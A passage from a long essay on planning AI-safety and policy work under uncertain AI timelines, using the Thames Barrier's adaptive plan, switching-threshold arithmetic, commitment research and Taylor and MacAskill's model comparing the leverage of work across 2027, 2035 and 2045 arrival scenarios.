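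Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a model of the Rhine delta and concluded only that it deserved more testing and use. London has been using a similar method for longer.

### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that can close the river to storm tides from the North Sea. Together with 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller barriers, it protects 1.42 million people, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). In 2012 the agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the rest of the century with several possible routes and a way to decide when to switch between them.

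The agency monitors ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- how often the barrier closes, and how reliably
- people, property, infrastructure and policy
- erosion and deposition
- wildlife habitat
- the river's social, cultural and commercial value
- attitudes to flood risk

Staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

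The clearest limit is on the barrier's closures, which should average no more than 50 a year because each one takes time from maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let staff leave the gates open on more tides, so the effective deadline for building them is the year the average is expected to reach 50.

In 2023 the agency changed two of the main dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

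| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency moved the upstream deadline even though in 2021 it had found no statistically significant increase in closures. It had, however, adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of ordinary high tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulated many possible futures, including the natural tidal cycles that bunch closures into certain years. The model's results helped bring the deadline forward by 15 years. Waiting for a significant rise in actual closures would have used up some of that time.

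The winter of 2013–14 tempted people to switch plans too early. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times, and London's mayor called for a review of the city's flood defences, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). But the limit on closures is an average, and that winter combined tidal surges with floods coming down the river. From then until mid-2020, no year had more than ten closures. River flows were also hard to interpret. Of those the Environment Agency analysed, 93 per cent had risen over 30 years, but it could not tell whether the rise would last.

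The hydrologist Hannah Cloke did see that winter as a warning. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, she says she would be more comfortable with a decision on the barrier before 2040, and points out that London got its current barrier 31 years after the flood that prompted it.

Cloke may have been right. The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, and a new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build. If it takes that long, a decision in 2040 would produce a barrier in 2070, ten to twenty years late. The government would need to decide by 2030 to have one by 2060, and would have needed to decide by 2020 to have one by 2050.

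Those dates assume the longest construction time, and the agency can gain some years by raising the upstream walls sooner. It already plans to stop using the barrier against river floods by 2035. Even so, *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) found no reason to change the 2070 date, and that judgement was in doubt less than four years later. The plan worked as an adaptive plan should, but it may still have set its most expensive decision too late. A planner has to estimate when a policy will fail and subtract the lead time of its replacement, and both estimates can be wrong. The agency raised its own estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from five years to between 10 and 15.

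Keeping options open uses up time too. The 2012 plan favoured two options for the barrier, but the 2023 update kept all of them open because their costs and benefits had become more similar. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) describes one option, a barrier with locks and a second set of gates, which would remove the limit on how often the barrier can close. Nobody can start building it while the choice remains open.

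AI strategists have a harder job than the agency. The sea at the mouth of the Thames has risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, so the agency only needs to check every five years. An AI campaign that checked its assumptions every five years would have missed every change since Lintz's post. Strategists also have to allow for companies and politicians sometimes misleading them, which isn't a problem when measuring sea level.

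### A rule for switching

Most signposts only change the probability that an assumption will fail, so the planner still needs to decide how high a probability is too high. Let staying with the current strategy be worth *A* if the assumption holds and *a* if it fails. Let the alternative be worth *B* in either case, less a switching cost, *K*. If *p* is the probability of failure, then:

Value of staying = (1 − *p*)*A* + *pa*

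Value of switching = *B* − *K*

Switching is better when *p* is greater than (*A* − *B* + *K*) ÷ (*A* − *a*).

Suppose the campaigners value their state law at 10 if Congress leaves it alone and at 1 if Congress overrides it. Work on a federal bill is worth 6 to them, minus 1 for the relationships and time they would lose by switching. They should switch if the chance of an override is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

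*K* includes only what they would lose from now on. The three years they have already spent do not appear in the formula, although the skills they gained in those years may make *A* larger.

The threshold is lower for smaller changes. If a faster, simpler version of the bill would be worth 8, minus 1 for the rewriting, the campaigners should rewrite the bill once the chance of failure passes 3/9, which is where the one-in-three trigger came from.

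They may also be able to wait. Suppose the chance of an override is 60 per cent, and a decisive signpost will show whether it is coming. Waiting for the signpost reduces the payoff by 0.5.

| Choice | Assumption holds (40%) | Assumption fails (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Switch now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then choose | 9.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Waiting is the best option, 1.5 ahead of switching immediately, even though the chance of failure is already above the threshold for switching. The campaigners would do better to switch immediately only if the loss from waiting rose from 0.5 to more than 2.

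Short timelines can make the loss from waiting that large. Suppose the campaigners keep working on their bill while they wait, so a year's delay harms only the alternative. If *q* is the chance that the delay makes the alternative too late to be worth anything, the loss from waiting is 0.5 + 0.6 × 5 × *q*, or 0.5 + 3*q*.

Suppose the alternative, such as help with congressional subpoenas, could take effect early in 2027. Ord's 10 per cent chance of arrival within three years implies roughly 3 per cent for one year, so the loss from waiting is about 0.6 and waiting is clearly worthwhile. On the November forecasts, *q* is between 35 and 65 per cent, and the loss is between about 1.6 and 2.5. Two groups could agree about everything in Congress and still disagree about whether to wait because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

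### When the signpost is unclear or late

Few signposts are decisive. If this one were right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not an override was coming, waiting would be worth about 5.6. At 60 per cent, it would be worth about 4.7, which is less than switching now. The signpost has to be right about two-thirds of the time to justify waiting.

A signpost can be perfectly accurate and still come too late to be useful. Suppose that by the time the answer comes, Congress has finished most of its work on a federal bill, and the alternative is worth 3 instead of 6. Waiting is then worth 4.7, which is less than switching now, so the campaigners should switch now. The president's signature on an override is too late in this way if it is the first sign of the override that the campaigners can see.

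Planners can watch for earlier signs, as the Environment Agency did when it modelled future closures instead of counting past ones. Early signs tend to be less reliable, however, so an early trigger should usually start something that takes little effort, such as drafting the alternative. If a signpost is ambiguous, planners can write down in advance how much evidence they will require. The campaigners, for example, might decide that two committee votes and a public statement from the president are enough.

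The people running a strategy can also set a date for the decision, since a date is harder to misread than most events. They might agree, for example, that if the evidence is still unclear by 30 June, they will compare the two strategies using their best estimate of *p* and act on the result. A legislature does something similar when it puts a review clause in a law. The date should leave enough time to carry out the alternative, and the Thames plan may have gone wrong by not leaving enough.

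### Leaving too late and leaving too early

Experiments suggest that people stay too long with plans they chose themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing $20 million between a company's two divisions. One division had already received $10 million, and the students were told how it had done since. When it had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million of the new money, while those who were told that a predecessor had chosen it gave it about $9 million.

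Advocates are especially at risk of escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing strategy because of what they have already put into it. They have usually told funders, legislators and friends that the strategy will work, so admitting otherwise is embarrassing. They may also find the mistake hard to recognize in themselves, because persistence is sometimes right. California's SB 53 became law because its supporters kept going after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047.

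Setting triggers in advance seems to help. In a later experiment (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw tried several ways to reduce commitment to a losing course. Setting a minimum target beforehand and agreeing to change the policy if results fell below it worked. So did judging people by how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. A funder could use both by agreeing on triggers with a grantee and promising not to punish the grantee for stopping when it reaches one.

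Andy Grove, who ran Intel with Gordon Moore in the 1980s, used a different test. Intel had started out making memory chips, but by 1985 Japanese companies were beating it in that market, and its managers had argued for about a year over what to do. In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Grove recalls asking Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them out. Moore answered that the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

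The campaigners could ask what a new director would do with their staff, money and contacts, and then what stops them from doing it themselves. The question works because a new director has no past decision to defend.

But a newcomer may underestimate what a switch would destroy, such as a state senator's trust. It may be best to ask the newcomer about *A*, *a* and *B*, and to ask the people who hold the relationships about *K*. Intel's success does not prove that the test works, because companies that asked the same question and made a bad exit seldom publish the story.

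Grove reports that by the time Intel's executives decided to switch, only one of the company's eight chip factories was still making memory. Production planners had been following a routine rule of allocating capacity to the most profitable products, so the switch had begun while the leaders were still arguing.

Leaving a strategy too early can do as much harm as leaving too late. In the campaigners' example, staying when the assumption fails is 4 worse than switching, and switching when it holds is 5 worse than staying. Several strategies that looked finished in early 2025 had revived by December 2026. A group that left one of them and then returned would have borne the burden of switching twice.

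Changing strategy often is itself risky. In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett studied over a thousand Finnish newspapers across almost two centuries. A newspaper that changed its content or how often it appeared was more likely to close soon afterwards. The added risk faded with time, but a newspaper that kept changing kept renewing it. Struggling newspapers may have been more likely to change, so the changes probably did not cause all of the closures.

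The timing of changes may matter as well as their number. Patricia Klarner and Sebastian Raisch found in *Move to the Beat* (2013) that European insurers that changed at regular intervals did better than those that changed irregularly. The results somewhat support scheduled reviews, though neither insurers nor newspapers are much like advocacy groups. A campaign could reconsider its whole strategy twice a year and leave it alone in between unless a trigger fires.

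### Acceptable everywhere or best on average

The switching rule requires a probability, and people often can't agree on one. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, is meant to work without one. As Haasnoot and colleagues describe it, analysts use a computer to generate many scenarios, then test each candidate action against them to find actions that perform acceptably across the whole set.

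Analysts often score a plan by its regret, meaning the gap between what it achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. One rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

In 2026 Ord criticised people who choose plans to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. They imagine spending years on a project and feeling foolish when AI suddenly makes it pointless. Ord argues that this feeling does not make the decision wrong. A slow project, like his book, can still be the better choice after allowing for the risk that AI arrives first.

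That is a good objection to basing the decision on embarrassment. A robustness theorist could reply that regret in this method means a measured shortfall in results, not a feeling, and that an expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If one campaigner puts the chance of an override at 50 per cent and another puts it at 60, under the switching rule the first should stay and the second should switch, even though neither could defend their figure to within ten points.

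But different tests of robustness can also lead to different decisions. In the campaigners' example, the largest regret is 4 for staying and 5 for switching, so they should stay if they want to minimise it. If they want a result of at least 4 in every future, they should switch, because staying might leave them with 1. Minimising the largest regret also gives a future with a 1 per cent chance as much weight as one with a 99 per cent chance. Practitioners often avoid this by finding the conditions in which a plan would fail and then asking whether those are likely enough to worry about, which requires a rough judgement of probability.

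Ord's own position is closer to robustness than his criticism suggests. He thinks deep uncertainty obliges planners to prepare for every time frame that experts find credible. If volcanologists disagree about whether an eruption is one year away or ten, a town needs an evacuation plan and should also start building defences against the lava. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned that people who try to do the most good possible usually meet diminishing returns. He has also warned that they can do serious harm by taking too many risks. So a planner can deny that regret is a reason to avoid ambitious work and still reject a plan that might end in disaster.

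As a practical compromise, the planner can run the switching rule with several people's probabilities. Their disagreement matters only if it changes the answer, in which case the planner can look for a plan that does acceptably on all of the estimates, or give up some value to get better information. For example, when waiting for a decisive signpost lowers the payoff by 0.5, waiting has the highest expected value at a probability of 60 per cent, a largest regret of 0.5 and a worst result of 4.5, so the expected-value rule and both robustness rules favour waiting.

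The state-law campaigners should stay with the state campaign, because an override without a good replacement looks well below 56 per cent likely after the midterms, and a draft federal bill would guard against one with little effort. The speed of AI progress is probably a larger threat to the campaign. If they put the chance of being too late above one in three, they should rewrite their state bill before doing anything else.

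## Comparing the value of work across timelines

The likeliest arrival date for transformative AI isn't automatically the best one to plan for. A planner may have little to do in a likely scenario, because governments and large foundations have already dealt with the danger, or because nobody could. An unlikely scenario may leave far more to do. The comparison needs three quantities:

Expected impact in a scenario = probability of the scenario × reduction in risk you can achieve there × value of the future if the world avoids the risk

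The leverage of work in a scenario is the amount it reduces the risk of disaster multiplied by the value of the future if disaster is avoided. Suppose a planner thinks AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving early and a 75 per cent chance of arriving late, and that their work would cut the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points in the early scenario and 1 point in the late one. If the future is worth the same in both cases, the early scenario contributes 1 point of expected risk reduction and the late one 0.75. The planner should therefore give more weight to early arrival, although it is only a third as likely.

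When comparing work across timelines, people most often leave out the value of the future. Stopping AI systems from seizing control of the world does less good if a small group of people seizes it instead.

### Taylor and MacAskill's model

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, puts rough numbers on that value. They compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help:

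- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies gets there first. AI then improves very quickly, mostly through better software, in a world much like the present one. People who fund AI safety have plenty of money but can't spend most of it in time.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI.
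- **End of 2045.** The United States and China are about equally likely to lead. AI improves more slowly once it has automated its own research, so people may be able to use human-level AI on safety problems for some time before anything stronger exists.

They also separate two kinds of work. One reduces the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humanity. The other, which they call trajectory work, improves the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives a formula for the combined gain in a given scenario:

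Gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *K* is the value of the future without one, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript *b* marks the default value, and *x* marks the value if you act. The first term is the gain from reducing takeover risk, and the second is the gain from trajectory work. If your work raises *P* from 70 to 72 per cent and *K* from 0.20 to 0.21, the first term is 0.004 and the second is 0.0072.

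To estimate *K*_b, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They each estimated four probabilities, every one of which takes for granted that there is no takeover and that the conditions above it hold:

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
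| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value, as the note gives it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Value, recomputed from the four factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

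"Extreme concentration of power" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's estimates of this risk explain why the middle date, 2035, does best. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a lead so large that no other country could stop it, and a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10 per cent chance of gaining such a lead, and a 50 per cent risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is about 24 per cent (0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50). By 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10 per cent, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30 per cent. By 2045, China's chance of dominance reaches 50 per cent, and the total risk is slightly higher than in 2027, even though the world has had much longer to prepare.

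The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics, and they hardly affect the result. "Good values" means values that would lead to a near-best future after enough reflection. MacAskill suspects few people have them, which is the main reason his totals are so much lower than Taylor's. The last row of probabilities covers people fixing their values too early, persuasive but false ideas spreading, and groups failing to make bargains that would benefit them all.

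The comparison between dates depends on ratios, so a low total does not in itself favour any date. On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario (0.27 ÷ 0.21), so someone trying to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29 per cent more in that scenario. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54 per cent. Work that would cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

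Taylor's figure of 0.14 for 2045 seems to be a mistake, since the four factors multiply to about 0.157. Correcting it doesn't change the order of the dates, but it lowers the extra risk reduction needed to favour 2045 over 2035 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet the threshold for 2027. If AI arrives that soon, there will be a shortage of skilled people, not money. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, which leave time to build organisations that can use large sums. By then, funders may also be able to hire AI workers, any number of which could do the same job equally well.

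For trajectory work they tentatively recommend still later dates, such as 2045, because they expect the chance of avoiding takeover to be higher by then and can't tell whether the future will be easier or harder to improve. Taylor's own figures suggest that work on preventing an American coup is an exception. The risk of such a coup is about 19 per cent in the 2027 scenario (0.85 × 0.22) and about 2.5 per cent in 2045 (0.35 × 0.07). There is over seven times as much risk to reduce in 2027, and a somewhat lower chance of avoiding takeover would not outweigh that.

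### How easily the ranking moves

Taylor describes three of the four rows as guesses whose basis is hard to explain, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one, failures of reflection. Taylor thinks these failures are more likely in 2045 than in 2027, while MacAskill thinks they are less likely. If Taylor used MacAskill's figures for that row only, the totals would be 0.145, 0.208 and 0.157, and 2045 would move ahead of 2027.

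The middle date, 2035, would still rank first, but changing one estimate could alter that. For 2035, Taylor puts the chance that a future civilisation will reflect well on its values at 55 per cent. If that were 42 per cent, the 2035 total would fall just below the 2027 total, and nobody can estimate this chance to within 13 points.

The authors first thought that longer timelines probably led to better futures, but changed their minds, largely because of China's growing chance of leading. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They think the useful lesson is to include the value of the future in the calculation.

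Their assumption about near-best futures also affects the result more than any single guess does. Suppose you are content with a future that avoids both tyranny and catastrophe, even if it falls far short of the best one. Then only the first two rows matter, and Taylor's totals are 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71. The thresholds for favouring 2027 over 2035 drop from 29 and 54 per cent to about 4 and 6 per cent. The third quantity in the formula then barely differs between dates, so the choice depends on the other two.

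### Advising a company or training students

In an invented example that uses the whole formula, a policy expert can either advise an AI company on its safety practices now or spend the next few years training students. The expert guesses how much each job would reduce the risk of takeover in each scenario, in chances per million, and uses Taylor's recomputed values for the future.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Total |
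|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | |
| Risk reduction from advising, per million | 10 | 3 | 1 | |
| Risk reduction from training, per million | 0 | 6 | 8 | |
| Expected impact of advising | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Expected impact of training | 0 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

Advising has the higher expected value. But if the probabilities were 10 per cent for 2027, 60 per cent for 2035 and 30 per cent for 2045, training would have the higher value, at about 1.36 to 0.74. If 2035 is always twice as likely as 2045, advising is better when the probability of the 2027 scenario is above about 30 per cent, and training is better below that.

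In November, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down, which puts them well above that line. Ord gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within three years, which probably puts him below it, although transformative AI may come somewhat later than automated research. They could agree about what each job achieves and still give the expert opposite advice.

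In this case, the flip point is much more sensitive to how much advising reduces the risk than to the value of the future. Replacing all of Taylor's values with MacAskill's moves the flip point only from 30 to 35 per cent, but it moves to 47 per cent if advising reduces the risk in 2027 by 5 per million instead of 10. So the expert would learn more by asking people inside the company whether anyone acts on outside advice than by thinking harder about the value of the future.

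The 2027 column also needs frequent correction. Taylor and MacAskill wrote with almost two years left before the end of 2027, and about 13 months are left now. Advising has lost a good part of the leverage it had in January if the expert would need six months to win the company's trust, but it may have lost very little if the company already trusts the expert.

### The case for focusing on short timelines

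Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of Ord's argument for planning across a broad range of dates. But he still thought most people, or at least most of the field's skilled labour, should focus on short timelines. He argued that work has more leverage if AI arrives early, that early arrival is likely enough to justify the focus, and that such work remains useful if AI arrives late.

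He argues that work now has more leverage partly because fewer people are working on the problem than will be later, so each one matters more. Taylor and MacAskill accept this but point out that the people already involved will also have more resources later. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. That growth could stop, and a larger group would help less if governments had already dealt with the easier problems.

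It is also unclear which timelines people are neglecting. Ord thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early, but AI safety specialists already hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. One reader of his essay disagreed about the specialists. In that reader's experience, researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how those problems would be solved if AI arrived soon, and too few people work on slowing AI down. Both could be right if specialists talk constantly about short timelines while many do research that needs long ones.

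Greenblatt also expects AI to be more dangerous if it arrives early, and thinks most interventions do more good when the danger is greater. Suppose the risk of takeover is 40 per cent if AI arrives early and 20 per cent if it arrives late, and the same effort removes a twentieth of the risk in either case. The effort then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points in the early scenario and 1 in the late one. The early reduction is 100 per cent larger, which exceeds both Taylor's threshold and MacAskill's.

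Taylor and MacAskill agree with Greenblatt that early arrival is probably riskier, though they mention one reason for doubt. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to give human values to than models built with some later method. They also think that experienced people working on takeover risk should focus on short timelines, so their disagreement with Greenblatt is mainly about trajectory work. Greenblatt says the objection he finds most persuasive is that a large share of effort should go to improving the future, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He currently rejects both claims, but with little confidence.

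He also argues, correctly, that planners can target their work better when the world has changed less, and can think more clearly about events that are close. For example, a person who expects AI in 2027 knows which companies to talk to. But familiarity can mislead even over short periods, as it did when people in AI governance prepared in detail for a second Democratic administration and Trump won instead.

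Greenblatt gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. Those figures are more cautious than the forecasts that followed in November. They still imply a 50 per cent chance that full automation takes more than five years, so they don't justify a focus on short timelines without his claims about leverage. Given those odds, someone whose work has twice as much leverage if full automation takes longer than five years would do better to focus on long timelines.

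Taylor and MacAskill give some support to his claim that short-timeline work transfers well. They note that urgent safety research builds a community of researchers who can later turn to other problems. Similarly, for the state-law campaigners, a simple bill that brings in incident reports quickly is still worth having if transformative AI takes until 2040, because the legislature can add to it.

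Other work aimed at short timelines could do harm if timelines are long. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gave the example of chip export controls. They slow China down for a few years, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. According to Ord, White House officials considered this effect when they drafted the controls, but had shorter timelines in mind. Another reader objected that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify racing to the frontier, which makes early arrival more likely.

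Greenblatt thinks work aimed at long timelines usually transfers less well to short ones. Half a training programme for students, for example, achieves little. Research may be different, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues, because AI systems could take over an unfinished research programme and complete it much faster than people would. A sceptical commenter on that post replied that finishing safety research sooner does not help if AI speeds up dangerous capabilities even more. Somebody would also have to persuade the heads of AI companies to spend computing power on the unfinished work. A slow research programme therefore keeps some value if AI arrives early, but probably less than its supporters hope unless people inside a company already want the results.

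Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighed similar lists of reasons and found those for short timelines a bit stronger. He suggested focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of arrival. That is around the start of 2029 on the distribution Ord took from Kokotajlo, and some time after 2031 on Ord's own forecast. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in principle one should weigh the impact across every date. The rule is useful for a planner with no time to fill in a table like the expert's, but it would give the adviser and the teacher the same target date even though their work produces results in different years.

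### When disaster looks likely

Greenblatt's view that risky scenarios offer more leverage becomes doubtful when the risk is extremely high. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why. A character asks a computer security expert to help a badly run start-up. The expert puts the odds against success at a million to one and thinks good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which still leaves the chance of success at about zero per cent. If the project started with a 15 per cent chance, the expert would think it well worth looking for ways to raise it to 30 or even 80 per cent.

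One approach assumes that effort multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. Work that doubles the odds raises a 1 per cent chance to 2 per cent, a 50 per cent chance to 67 and a 95 per cent chance to 97, so effort does the most good when the outcome is uncertain.

The table applies this to two planners, with invented chances of avoiding disaster.

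| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: chance before the work | 1% | 20% |
| Pessimist: gain from doubling the odds | 1 point | 13 points |
| Optimist: chance before the work | 60% | 95% |
| Optimist: gain from doubling the odds | 15 points | 2 points |

The pessimist should plan for late arrival even if early arrival is four times as likely, because the expected gain is about 2.7 points from late arrival (0.2 × 13.3) and about 0.8 from early arrival (0.8 × 1). The optimist should plan for early arrival even if late arrival is four times as likely, because the expected gain is about 3 points from early arrival and 2 from late arrival. Delaney draws the same two conclusions. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall will find most of the danger in unusually early scenarios, while someone who thinks it is very likely may find that the world survives mainly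 in late ones.

The pessimist's reasoning is known as "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game and plans as if one of them will come. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recommended this attitude to people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues similarly that if nothing can reduce the risk in the near term, work on near-term approaches is useless by assumption, and researchers should start larger projects that they will probably not live to finish.

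The argument is valid, but it depends on near-term work being close to hopeless, which the post's own author doesn't believe. A commenter on the post argues that people have hardly tried any near-term approaches, so nobody can be confident that all of them would fail. In the table, if the pessimist's chance of surviving early arrival were 10 per cent instead of 1, doubling the odds would add 8 percentage points. With early arrival four times as likely as late, the pessimist should then plan for early arrival after all.

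Planning for the worlds where success is possible also tempts people to assume whatever makes their favourite project useful. Ladish warns against these "comfortable improbabilities". A researcher may assume that AI will take twenty years, that alignment will be easy and that governments will cooperate, because their project needs all three. Ladish accepts working on one unlikely thing if every successful plan would require it. A pessimist could check an assumption the same way, by asking whether it is necessary for survival or only for the project.

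Ladish suggests looking for outs, one of which is a governance strategy that gains time. The formula at the start of this section handles such strategies badly because it treats the arrival date as fixed, whereas a successful slowdown moves the world from one scenario to another. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60 per cent in the 2027 scenario and 80 per cent in the 2035 scenario. On Taylor's values, moving from 2027 to 2035 is worth 0.09 (0.8 × 0.27 − 0.6 × 0.21), while cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2027 scenario is worth 0.0021. A campaign for a slowdown would therefore do more good than that cut if its chance of causing the delay were above about 2.3 per cent.

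That estimate probably overstates the campaign's value. Taylor and MacAskill expect a better future in 2035 partly because late arrival would suggest that AI is hard to improve, so it would also advance more slowly once it had automated its own research. A deliberate slowdown would not make AI harder to improve. If companies went back to full speed when it ended, the world would have had eight more years to prepare, but officials might have no more time to react than they would in 2027.

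## Which work must start now and which can wait

If governments agree in 2029 to slow AI down, they will need monitoring equipment that takes years to develop, so work on it has to start before then. They will also need a handbook for inspectors, but that can wait, because someone could write a better one once the equipment exists. Planners therefore have to decide when to start each piece of work, as well as which work does the most good.

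Four things make the starting date matter:

- An opportunity may close. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass an AI law in its first few months, if it passes one at all.
- Some steps have to follow one another. A junior official can't become a senior one without doing the jobs in between.
- Some work grows. People who join a research field train others, so an early start leaves the field larger at every later date.
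- Information improves. A researcher who waits will know more about the dangerous systems and may have better tools.

Closing opportunities and growth are reasons to start work now, while the prospect of better information is a reason to wait. If a project has lead time *L*, AI arrives at time *T* and late work is worthless, then postponing the project by *d* years makes it worthless with probability P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *d*). This is the chance that AI arrives after the work would have been ready but before the postponed version is. Planners have to estimate the other three effects separately.

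### Two early accounts

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. He compared planners to nearsighted people because both see distant things poorly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

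Ord thought other work was worth more if done early. This includes changing course, because a movement that is training the wrong specialists wastes more effort the longer it continues, and self-improvement, such as getting a degree or political influence. He thought the largest gains came from growth. An hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later, but a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He was least sure about work that must be done in stages, one after another. Business examples suggested that it needed a head start of only a couple of years.

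He therefore recommended spending about a decade on growth and course-setting, and doing most of the direct research afterward. He made an exception for early research that attracted academics to a risk or showed whether it was credible.

This advice depended on having a lot of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.4 times as large in two. The decade in his advice also ended in 2024, so direct work is due even on his original schedule.

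*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct work early even when AI is probably far off. When nobody knows how hard a problem is to within a factor of a thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work the problem will receive before AI arrives. If AI comes soon, *x* will be small, so each person's contribution counts for more.

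He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is:

(*p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied between five and eight guesses for each ratio:

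| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done by 2015, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the problem of AI coming soon was worth about three times as much as extra work on the problem of AI coming later, even though AI was much more likely to come later.

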